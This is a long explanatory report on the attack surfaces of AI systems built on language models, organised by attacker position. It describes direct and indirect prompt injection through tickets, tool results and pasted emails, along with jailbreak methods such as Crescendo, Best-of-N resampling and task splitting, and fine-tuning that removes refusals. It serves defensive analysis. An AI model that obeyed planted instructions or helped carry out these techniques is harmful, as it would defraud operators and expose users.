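# Attack surfaces of deployed AI systems by attacker position: API users, authors of retrieved data and controllers of tools

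## What a deployed AI system reads and who writes it

A deployed AI system is a trained language model together with the software that supplies it with text and acts on its replies. Its attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can put something into the system or get something out of it. In ordinary software, these points are network ports, login forms and upload fields. A system built on a language model has all of these, but its attack surface also includes every piece of text the model reads, because instructions and information both reach the model as text. Several parties usually write that text. A customer types a question, a stranger may have written the web page the system retrieves to answer it, and another company may run a program the system calls in the process.

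The provider is the company that trains a model and sells access to it, usually through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and receives a reply. An operator is a company that builds its own application on the provider's model. An API user is anyone who can send requests and read the replies. This can be a developer, whose requests go straight to the provider's API, or an end user, whose requests pass through an operator's application. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many applications, and that each application can add vulnerabilities of its own, such as the exposure of the operator's data.

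### One request, from question to refund

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant on its website that runs on a provider's model. The assistant can search the shop's help pages and its archive of customer tickets (customers' complaints and the staff's answers), call a parcel-tracking tool that another company runs, and issue refunds. A customer opens the chat and writes that a kettle ordered two weeks ago has not arrived.

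The shop's software combines that message with other text to form the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. OpenAI has published the layout for its gpt-oss models under the name "harmony". A system message comes first, with the model's identity, the current date and the amount of reasoning wanted. A developer message follows, with the operator's instructions, which most people call the system prompt, and descriptions of the tools the operator has made available. The user's message is third. Reserved markers show where each message begins and ends, and a short header gives its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The software turns all of this into one sequence of tokens, each a number that represents a word or part of a word.

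The model can extend the row with an answer for the customer or with a tool call, which is a message addressed to a named tool with structured arguments. For the kettle, the model would address the tracking tool and give the parcel number. The model then stops, and the shop's software makes the call, appends the result as a new message, and sends the whole row back to the model. In OpenAI's worked example, a question about the weather in San Francisco, the row on the second pass contains the instructions, the tool descriptions, the question, the model's written reasoning, the call and the returned temperature in one sequence.

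Anthropic's API combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and the operator's own prompt into a single system prompt, according to the company's guide *Define tools*. Other providers' formats differ in detail. *Define tools* recommends describing each tool in at least three or four sentences and calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work. The model relies on a tool's description to decide when to call the tool and what to send, so the person who writes the description influences both.

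The help pages and tickets reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context, so the model can answer from them without having to rely on what it retained from training. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant. When a user asks for a company's net income in one quarter, the system fetches documents about the company's results and adds their text to the context, alongside the system prompt and the conversation. The shop's search might return a help page on late deliveries and two old tickets about missing kettles.

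Vassilev and colleagues define an agent as a software system that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (by calling a function, for example) and puts the result into the next prompt. The shop's assistant is an agent because the model chooses which tools to call and in what order. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing the call and updating the state, repeated until the system reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Between calls, the system keeps the conversation so far, intermediate results and working notes. Some systems also store notes from one conversation for use in another. The shop's assistant, for example, might record that a customer prefers refunds to replacements. Anthropic's engineering advice notes that an agent in a loop generates more and more data that could matter for the next turn. The operator's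 instructions stay the same length, so their share of the context tends to shrink as the work goes on.

### Who can write each text

By the time the assistant decides about the refund, its context may hold all of the following.

| Text | How it enters the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's opening text and formatting instructions | The provider's software adds it to each request | The provider |
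| System prompt | The shop sends it with each request | The shop's staff |
| Descriptions of the search and refund tools | The shop sends them with each request | The shop's staff |
| Description of the tracking tool | The shop sends it with each request | The tracking company, if the shop uses the wording it supplies |
| Message in the chat | The end user types it | Any customer |
| Help pages | The search returns them | Anyone with editing rights on the shop's site |
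| Customer tickets | The search returns them | Any customer who has ever filed one, and the staff who replied |
| Tracking result | The tracking tool returns it | The tracking company, and whoever supplies its data |
| Refund result | The shop's payment software returns it | The shop |
| Stored notes | The software loads them from earlier conversations | The model, working from anything it read at the time |
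| The model's earlier reasoning and tool calls | The software keeps them in the row | The model, working from everything above |

Customers wrote half of every ticket, though an engineer could easily class the tickets as internal data because they sit on the shop's own servers behind its own login. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the stores behind a company's private document search among the components that the system's security depends on, but they class documents that users upload as hostile. A ticket archive fits both descriptions. How to classify it depends mainly on who could write the text and very little on where the shop stores it.

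Customers cannot edit the assistant's stored notes directly, but they can also influence what the notes contain. The model writes the notes from customers' conversations and documents, so a false statement in a ticket can reappear weeks later as the assistant's own note.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Providers try to rank these texts by authority. In the harmony layout, system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, the model's own messages and tool results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the underlying idea a chain of command, in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each carry a level of authority and the model is supposed to settle conflicts accordingly. If models always applied the ranking, an instruction in an old ticket to pay a refund would have no more force than any other sentence a customer wrote. But models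 learn the ranking in training, and nothing in the token sequence enforces it.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which lets an attacker put instructions in the data a model reads. They compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to address databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's input, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to execute it.

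Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection but lacks an equivalent remedy. A programmer can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's input as a value that the database engine will not interpret as a command, whatever it contains. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, warns that security professionals who miss this difference will choose the wrong protections. He argues that a database distinguishes commands from data, whereas a model only predicts the next token. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. The model may follow instructions that a candidate has hidden in a CV, and the recruiter has no equivalent of the parameterised query to mark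 the CV as data only. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve this problem.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. The shop's assistant fits this description because it can issue refunds and customers cannot. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

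Role markers do not separate instructions from data as a parameterised query does. The operator's software can prevent outsiders from forging the markers, but the text between them still enters the same sequence as all the other text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an openly released OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's own reasoning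 an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. Without any tags, the figure was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, because the style of the writing outweighed the tag.

That result comes from one conversation in one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. A probe also measures only what the activations encode, not how the model will act on it, but they report that the degree of confusion predicts whether a planted instruction will succeed.

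Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, offer a mathematical argument that training cannot remove the problem completely. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and "refund" gets the same vector whether the shop or a stranger wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer has to tell from a representation inside the model whether its source was trusted, and that trusted and untrusted sources are equally common. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

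error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the observer is still wrong 5% of the time. The next step is that the model's attention mechanism mixes values from untrusted tokens into the computation that yields refusals and tool calls. The last is that training covers finitely many examples, whereas an attacker can re-encode the same content in endless ways. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that such decisions depend only on what the untrusted text means, regardless of its encoding.

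This requirement is easy to meet, since even a model that obeyed every order in every ticket, however spelled, would satisfy it. The proof also has a weakness, because the overlap is certain only for single word vectors. Deeper in the model, each token's representation also depends on its position and context, and there the proof assumes an overlap that training might in principle remove. The gardening measurements suggest that current training has not removed it. Even so, the theorem shows only that there is no guarantee, and it gives no estimate of how often attacks work.

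It also doesn't apply to some designs: separate processing for trusted and untrusted text, attention that excludes untrusted tokens, and an outside program that makes the final decision on tool calls. The shop could adopt the last of these with ordinary code that checks every refund against the order records. Pant and colleagues see a precedent in the buffer overflow, an attack in which data written to a computer's memory runs as a program. Engineers needed roughly three decades and several layers of protection to contain it, including a 2003 hardware feature that marks regions of memory as non-executable. David C is less hopeful, because those protections worked only on processors that already handled instructions and data differently.

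### What attackers want, and when they act

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems by four goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's access to the system or its functions. Text on one of the shop's help pages might instruct the model to do a long, pointless task before each answer, or lead it to treat the tracking tool as off limits. An integrity violation makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants, such as a refund for a kettle that arrived on time or a reply that sends customers to a fake login page. A privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information, which can include the training data, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and anything the system reads while running, such as the many names and addresses in the shop's tickets.

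The taxonomy adds one goal specifically for generative AI, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its outputs. For example, an attacker might get the shop's assistant to write material that the provider's safety rules forbid. The shop's customers may notice nothing, because the harm comes later, when someone uses the output.

The taxonomy also divides attacks by the stage at which they occur, and attackers by what they can control, from training data to single queries. A training-time attack changes what the model learns. Providers collect much of their training text from the public web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy domains that a published dataset still lists and replace their pages. An attacker can also offer a tampered model for others to build on, and researchers have found that hidden behaviour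 in such a model can survive further training by the people who adopt it.

An inference-time attack targets the model in use and leaves its weights unchanged. It works through the context or through careless handling of the output, as when software runs a command that the model wrote and no person checked. A planted ticket can take effect in the next conversation that retrieves it. The effect ends once the staff delete the ticket, unless the assistant has copied the contents into its notes. A poisoned training example has to be in place before the provider trains the model, but its effect can then reach every operator who builds on that model. Researchers also use the word "poisoning" for planting documents in a RAG system's collection. Vassilev and colleagues class that technique as an attack on models in use, under indirect prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in material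 that a system reads on someone else's behalf.

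## Attacker position: what an attacker can write, see and repeat

An attacker's position is what their relationship to the system lets them write to, observe and repeat. Suppose a customer and a parcel company's driver each want the shop's assistant to pay a refund that the shop does not owe. The customer can open the chat, type a demand, read the reply and try another wording. The driver can type a delivery note that the tracking tool will return with the parcel's status, but never sees the chat and cannot tell whether the assistant has read the note. Even if both write the same sentence, the shop can close the customer's account after ten suspicious messages but may never learn the driver's name.

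We describe each position with six questions, and the table gives the answers for the typical member of each group. A tool's controller is whoever writes its description and decides what the tool returns.

| Question | Developer | End user | Author of retrieved data | Controller of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the context do they write? | Almost everything except the provider's own text and the model's replies | Their messages and any files they attach | A page, email, ticket or other document that the system may fetch | The tool's description and the results it returns |
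| What do they observe? | Full replies and tool calls, sometimes with token probabilities | Whatever the application displays | Usually nothing, unless a successful attack sends them something | The arguments of every call to the tool |
| How many tries do they get? | As many as they pay for, within the provider's limits | As many as the application allows | One each time a system reads the text | One each time a system reads the description or calls the tool |
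| Can anyone identify them and cut them off? | The provider can, through the account and payment details | The operator can, if the application requires a login | Seldom: the operator can remove the text without knowing who wrote it | The operator can disconnect the tool |
| What authority does the system give their text? | Less than the provider's rules, more than a user's messages | Less than the developer's instructions | None, by design | None for results, by design; the description arrives among the operator's instructions |
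| Who is the victim? | The provider, and anyone the output harms | The operator, its other customers, and anyone the output harms | The user whose request the system is serving, and the operator | The user whose request the system is serving, and the operator |

Vassilev and colleagues separate direct from indirect attacks by who the attacker is. The attacker is the system's primary user in a direct attack and a third party in an indirect one, where the primary user is often the person harmed. Against direct attacks, they suggest logging what users do, banning malicious users, verifying identities and capping the number of queries. These measures all act on the account that sent the request, which belongs to an innocent customer when the driver's note causes the refund.

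The row on authority shows what providers intend. According to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's chain of command ranks untrusted text last, below even the defaults that users can change. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to obey the higher-ranked developers and users except for certain categories of instruction, including harmful ones such as a request for help with a violent act. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that most agents in practice treat material from their environment as highly trusted, although it ranks last. Chu calls this principal trust inversion, where a principal is a party whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The driver's note succeeds only if the assistant gives it authority that it should not have, whereas a customer already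 has some authority.

### Four capabilities and five classes of adversary

The NIST taxonomy describes attackers on generative systems by four capabilities. With training data control, an attacker can insert or change some of the examples a model learns from. With query access, they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With resource control, they can change documents, web pages or other material the model takes in while running. With model control, they can change the model's parameters, through openly available weights or a provider's fine-tuning service.

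Query access gives some attackers more control and information than others. Vassilev and colleagues note that some services let the caller set the temperature (how randomly each token is chosen) or raise the odds of particular tokens, and that some return probabilities or several alternative answers. A developer may have all of these options, while an end user has only those that the operator's application passes on.

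Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort attackers into five classes. An external attacker talks to the agent with no more access than any user has. A malicious content provider controls data the agent might read, and may never have used the agent. A supply-chain attacker tampers with something the system depends on, such as a plugin or a model checkpoint. An insider has direct access to the configuration, prompts or secrets. In the last class, compromised service, the attacker has taken over an outside service that the agent trusts, such as the email account it sends reports from.

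| Position | NIST capability | Class in *SoK* |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Query access, plus model control where the provider offers fine-tuning | External attacker |
| End user | Query access | External attacker |
| Author of retrieved data | Resource control | Malicious content provider |
| Controller of a tool | Resource control for results; no clear match for the description | Malicious content provider, supply-chain attacker or compromised service |

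The first three rows match well. *SoK* merges developers with end users, which matters little for many attacks, though a developer writes far more of the context. The full name of the insider class is "Insider/Developer", but it covers people on the operator's side, not outside customers of the provider. Training data control has no row because it belongs to training-time attacks, and the insider has none because insiders do not attack from outside.

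The tracking company could fall into three of the five classes. If it returns crafted responses, it is a malicious content provider, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a third-party API as an example of that class. If it supplies a plugin with hidden behaviour, it is a supply-chain attacker. If a criminal has broken into its servers, it is a compromised service. In the NIST taxonomy, a tool's results fit resource control. The taxonomy mentions third-party plugins under the software supply chain, but the attacks it describes there are data poisoning and model poisoning, and its definitions of the four capabilities do not mention a tool's description.

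Other threat models also differ in how they divide control of tools between attackers. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) separates attackers who control outside content from those who develop components such as tools and plugins. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) groups manipulated API responses with outside content and manipulated tools with the supply chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a separate class for compromised tools but also lists tool outputs under hostile content. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets one attacker change anything that an outside provider supplies, including a tool's description and the results it returns.

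That last arrangement is closest to the position in the tables and best describes the tracking company. The same company writes the description that influences when the model calls the tool, reads the arguments the model sends, and then chooses a result to suit them, which a page author cannot do. Splitting the company's powers between "content" and "supply chain" also encourages an operator to inspect the tool only once, at installation, and then treat its results as someone else's responsibility.

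### Knowledge, goal and technique

Chu separates an attacker's position from three properties it is easily confused with: knowledge, goal and persistence, which is whether the attacker makes a single attempt or runs a long campaign. Knowledge ranges from black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, through grey-box to white-box, where they have everything, including the weights.

Chu gives GCG, a method that uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of characters that will make it comply, as an example of an attack that is external in position and white-box in knowledge. An outsider can have white-box knowledge because anyone can download an open model and compute gradients on their own copy. If the shop runs that model, a customer in the chat window can inspect the same weights. Vassilev and colleagues report that some strings found on open models also work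 on closed systems that the attacker can reach only through an API.

Threat models often combine what an attacker can access with what the attacker knows. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a "web-level attacker" who can publish pages, send emails or add entries to shared databases, but has no access to the agent's system prompt, weights or execution environment. This attacker may still know the system prompt if someone else has extracted and posted it. *Taming OpenClaw* assumes that none of its attackers can see the model's internal computations during use. That is reasonable when the model runs on someone else's server, but an attacker could still study an identical copy on their own machine.

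Attackers in the same position can have different goals. A customer might want a refund, other customers' addresses or a text that the provider's rules forbid. But some goals are pointless from certain positions. The driver cannot read the assistant's replies and so gains little from making it write forbidden text.

Attackers in different positions can also use the same techniques. Vassilev and colleagues note that planted text can use the same kinds of jailbreak as typed text. The shop therefore can't tell from the word "jailbreak" in an incident report whether to look for a malicious customer or a document with planted text.

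### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory, where it stored statistics on how people used the programming language. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the records.

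The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who had given it the permission, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. He rejects the idea of having the compiler check for the billing file's name, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added.

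His remedy is a capability, meaning a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. This sense of the word is older than NIST's. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not supply that file as the output.

The shop's assistant also has two sources of authority, the shop that lets it issue refunds and the customer who makes a request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) studies this arrangement with an attacker who "controls content, not code". This attacker might write a support ticket or a web page to get the agent to make a tool call with arguments the attacker chooses, such as a refund to the attacker's own account. Hardy's remedy partly works here. The refund tool could accept only references to the logged-in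 customer's orders and pay only to the original card. The customer might still persuade the assistant to refund a kettle that arrived on time, but could no longer collect a refund for someone else's order.

Hardy's compiler wrote to the wrong file only because its user named that file in the place meant for a file name, but a language model can take direction from any sentence in its context. David C passes on a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant could not issue refunds while reading the driver's note, because the driver cannot issue any.

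To apply this rule, the software has to know who wrote what. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) avoids this requirement by assuming an attacker who has a valid low-privilege login and can put any text into the context, as the user or through retrieved documents, decide every tool call and read everything that comes back. The system must still protect its data. This is a sound way to design the check on refunds, since a check that withstands a fully hostile agent will also withstand any customer or driver. But the shop can't use it to work out which of them to expect as an attacker, or whether closing an account would help.

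Some attacks involve no deputy. A developer who uses their own account to get the model to write forbidden text obtains an output the provider did not want to sell, without using anyone else's access to files or money.

### The arithmetic of tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore

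probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding in ten tries, a slightly better than even chance in 69, about a 63% chance in 100, and a more than 95% chance in 299. An attack that fails 99 times in 100 may look harmless in a test, but an end user could make it work by repeating it for an afternoon.

The shop can change these odds by cutting the customer off. Suppose that each failed try leads the shop to close the account with probability d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

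p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 1% and d at 5%, this comes to about 17%, however patient the attacker is. An attacker who can open new accounts gets another 17% chance with each one, and four accounts bring the total to 52%. Bans without identity checks therefore protect much less than the 17% figure suggests.

If N systems each read a planted text once and it misleads each with probability p, it misleads N × p of them on average. A web page with a 1% chance of misleading each assistant misleads an average of 100 if 10,000 assistants read it, and its author doesn't have to send any queries. But the author cannot retry against a particular assistant, so the chance of misleading one company's assistant is still 1% if it reads the page once. Planting text therefore suits an attacker who will accept any victim, while query access is better for one who has a specific target and can open an account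 there.

The average is N × p whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the spread around it depends on independence. With independent outcomes, the page would nearly always mislead between 70 and 130 assistants. If all 10,000 ran the same model with the same settings and reacted identically, there would be a 1% chance that the page misled all of them and a 99% chance that it misled none, so the average would still be 100. Real assistants fall between these two cases, because many share a model but few share a system prompt.

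Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that lower the chance of success for an attacker with query access. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating that input a hundred times adds nothing to the first try. A measured success rate of 1% can also be an average over requests with very different rates. Perhaps one forbidden request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do. An attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 100 times then succeeds 1% of the time, instead of the 63% predicted by the formula for independent attempts.

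The formula errs in the other direction when attackers learn from their failures. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) test defences against an automated attacker acting as the user. The attacker keeps its goal fixed and rewrites the prompt after each attempt, using the agent's response and a judge's feedback. Each version runs in a fresh copy of the task, and the researchers then test the strongest one against the defence. In a second attack, the user breaks the goal into several plausible requests and writes each one based on what the agent has done so far. Neither attack is a series of separate draws at a fixed p, because each new prompt depends on earlier results.

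Defenders can learn from the same failures. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine an attack, so an operator who logs failed tool calls may notice it early.

The author of a planted page gets much less feedback than an API user. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that make a system send private data to an address the attacker controls. The attacker learns that an injection worked when the data arrives, but can't tell a failed injection from a page that no system read.

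### Hard cases: why a channel does not identify an author

Ruan and colleagues define each of their four attackers by one channel the attacker controls: the user's task, outside content, stored memory or an installed skill (an add-on the agent can use). These definitions are convenient for experiments, but in running systems text often arrives through a channel its author cannot access.

Suppose a fraudster sends a customer an email about a delivery problem and includes an instruction for any assistant that might read it. The customer pastes the email into the shop's chat and asks whether it is genuine. The text arrives in a user message, but the fraudster has no account at the shop, gets one try and sees no reply, and the customer is the likely victim. In these respects the fraudster is in the position of an author of retrieved data. The fraudster's instruction may carry more authority,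 however, because a passage in a user's message can be given the user's authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a default for such cases from the first version of the Model Spec: the model should treat quoted text in any message, attached files and tool outputs as information and not as instructions. For quoted text, the rule mentions quotation marks and formats such as JSON and XML. Customers who paste a plain email add none of these, so the model has to infer where the customer's words end.

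A customer can also hold two positions at once, because position is a relation between a person and one system. Someone who files a ticket is an end user of the chat assistant. Suppose the shop's staff have their own assistant, which summarises tickets and can approve large refunds. To that system the customer is an author of retrieved data, with no login and no view of its replies. The customer is still better placed than an anonymous page author, because they can file another ticket and see whether money arrives, but the shop knows their name. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) groups malicious users and compromised content sources under one heading, the external input provider. This is reasonable for a paper about text that gets into an agent's stored memory, since either kind of attacker can leave once the text is there.

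A search tool that works correctly can still return a page an attacker planted, and the text will arrive marked as the tool's result. Disconnecting the tool would leave the shop without search, and the page would stay online for everyone else. This marking can also undermine the defence that Gao and colleagues propose. Their defence finds the span of text that guided a tool call, identifies the span's provider from the markers and annotations around it, and flags the call if the provider has less authority than the call requires. For a fetched page, the markers may name only the search tool. If the operator had given the tool enough authority for refunds, every page it fetched would have the same authority, unless the annotations also recorded where the page came from.

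An API key is a secret string that identifies a developer to the provider, and a thief who has one can write, read and repeat whatever that developer can. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* puts stolen credentials in the same class as malicious users, which is right for the first three questions in the table, but the answers on identity and victims change. The provider's records point to the key's owner, who pays the bill and loses access if the provider bans the account. The provider can stop the thief by cancelling the key without learning who the thief was.

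Attackers can also combine positions in sequence. Before publishing, a page author might buy API access, build an assistant that resembles the targets and test versions of the page on it to get the feedback they lacked. If testing raises the chance that the page misleads an assistant from 1% to 5%, a page read by 10,000 assistants misleads 500 on average instead of 100. The failures David C hopes to catch then happen in the attacker's own application, where the targets' operators have no logs and only the provider might see them. The gain depends on how closely the test assistant matches the targets, whose system prompts and tools the author may have to guess.

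Some attackers write nothing into the model's context, so the first row of the table is blank for them. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who only watches the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets, which change when an agent searches the web or generates an image. From these patterns, a classifier identified which of 50 agents was in use with 86.7% accuracy, when the traffic came only from those 50. The researchers also guessed users' occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the right occupational category was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. Defenses that filter or change the text the model reads would not stop this attack.

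A customer of a fine-tuning API submits training examples, and the provider adjusts a copy of the model to fit them. The customer has a developer's account, but Vassilev and colleagues class this access as model control, and they describe attackers who use it to remove a model's refusals. This is a training-time attack, carried out before there is any context to write to, but the provider can still identify and ban the attacker like any other developer. Once the refusals are gone, the change affects every request the attacker sends to that copy, so the attack doesn't have to work again in each new conversation, as a jailbreak does.

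## API users who make the system break its rules

The attacker is the user, either a customer typing in a shop's chat window or a developer with an API key. They want something the system's rules forbid, and the harm falls on someone else.

The assistant in the shop's chat must follow both the provider's safety rules, which apply in every application, and the shop's own instructions. The safety rules forbid writing malicious software, and a customer's input that gets the model to write it anyway is a jailbreak. The shop pays for the tokens, but the victims are the people whose computers the software later infects. Another customer might type what looks like a notice from the shop's management, telling the assistant to approve every refund today. If the model follows the notice instead of the shop's real instructions, that is a direct prompt injection, and the shop loses the money.

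A provider can train a model to refuse to write malicious software, because that rule is the same everywhere, but not to know whether a particular refund is due, because that depends on the shop's order records. A customer can also try to get a refund without giving the assistant any instruction, by falsely claiming that a kettle never arrived. The shop's human staff face the same fraud, and the obvious way to check the claim is to look at the tracking record.

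Vassilev and colleagues call any attack by the system's primary user a "direct prompting attack". They count direct prompt injection as the subset in which the user's text comes after instructions with higher authority, such as the system prompt. They define a jailbreak by its purpose, getting around restrictions on outputs, so one message can be both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. Their taxonomy also includes users who extract the system prompt or other private text from the context, and users who manipulate an agent's tool calls, in the worst case to run their own commands on the operator's database. Developers who call the provider's API directly write the system prompt themselves, so the only rules they can break are the provider's.

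### Why the position is strong

Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that hand-written jailbreaks exploit. The first is competing objectives. Providers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker looks for a request, often a role-play, that makes these objectives conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to process many languages, encodings and styles, but its safety training covers fewer of them, so it may follow a harmful request in an unusual form instead of refusing it.

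An attacker seldom knows in advance which form will work, but an API user can find out by trying, because replies arrive within seconds and even a refusal shows which wording failed. Automated attackers of the kind that Ruan and colleagues used can do this search with only query access to the models involved, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and the prompts they find sometimes work on other companies' models too. In the Crescendo method, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. Its inventors first did this by hand and then had another model write the prompts.

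Attackers can also divide a forbidden project into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company detected between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who used free accounts to build phishing pages and spyware aimed at people in Iran. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The actor then split the work into ordinary web-development tasks spread over later, smaller sessions, where Anthropic admits its safeguards performed less consistently. The report gives no refusal rate for the divided requests, so the size of the difference is unknown.

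Splitting works because the model can assess only what is in its context, and no single context contains the whole plan. In another case from the report, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses through individually routine quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches. But the attacker has to know how to divide the project and put the results back together. In the weapons software cases Anthropic describes, the actors already had the hardware and knew how to use it.

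Developers can also write a cover story into the system prompt, whereas an end user has to persuade the model to set aside the operator's instructions. A studio in China used Claude to run fake profiles in more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio's system prompt resembled that of any role-play or companion app, and a single exchange revealed neither the deception nor the charges to users. In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model stayed in character.

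### Trying again, thousands of times

A developer can also set the temperature. At zero, a model gives much the same answer each time. A higher setting makes the answers vary more, so a refused request may succeed when it is sent again. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how much an attacker gains from this. They sent each of 159 harmful requests from a standard test set repeatedly at temperature 1, making small random changes to the characters that left the request readable. They stopped after the first success or after 10,000 attempts. A model graded the replies, and the researchers checked every apparent success by hand.

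Only one request in the set (0.6%) succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when sent once in plain form. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 varied attempts and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, it was 50% after 100 attempts, a run that cost $9, and 89% after 10,000. These figures are historical because providers have replaced both models. OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, *Deprecations*, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

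The random changes mattered more than the repetition. After 500 varied attempts, Hughes and colleagues had succeeded with 56% of the requests on GPT-4o, 22 times the rate of about 2.5% for 500 unchanged attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 68% and about 19%. At temperature zero, repeating an unchanged request barely helped. No particular change worked reliably. When the researchers resent a prompt that had succeeded, it worked again only about 20% of the time.

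The results also show how far real attempts depart from the formula for independent tries. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and the formula would then predict 93% after 500 attempts and practically 100% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues measured 68% and 78%. Some requests evidently gave way quickly while others resisted thousands of attempts. The researchers fitted the overall curve with a power law,

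−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 attempts they could predict the final rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, which suggests that a provider could estimate the effect of a long attack from a short test.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) later reported that this curve does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had found that the curve switches to exponential growth at large N, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets. In a set of 159 requests, the hardest has some fixed chance of success. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, that chance alone determines how fast the remaining failures disappear. An attacker can choose from an unlimited number of requests, and there may always be a harder one, so a curve that reaches 100%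 on a test set doesn't prove that enough attempts will eventually overcome any refusal.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) concerns what counts as an attempt. Researchers often store M attempts for each request, count the k that succeeded, and calculate the chance that N attempts drawn at random include at least one success:

ASR(N) = average over requests of [1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)]

C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. If 5 of 100 stored attempts succeeded, then 10 drawn at random include at least one success 42% of the time. The formula is exact for the stored attempts, but it describes a real attacker only if those attempts differed, either in the prompt or in the target's behaviour.

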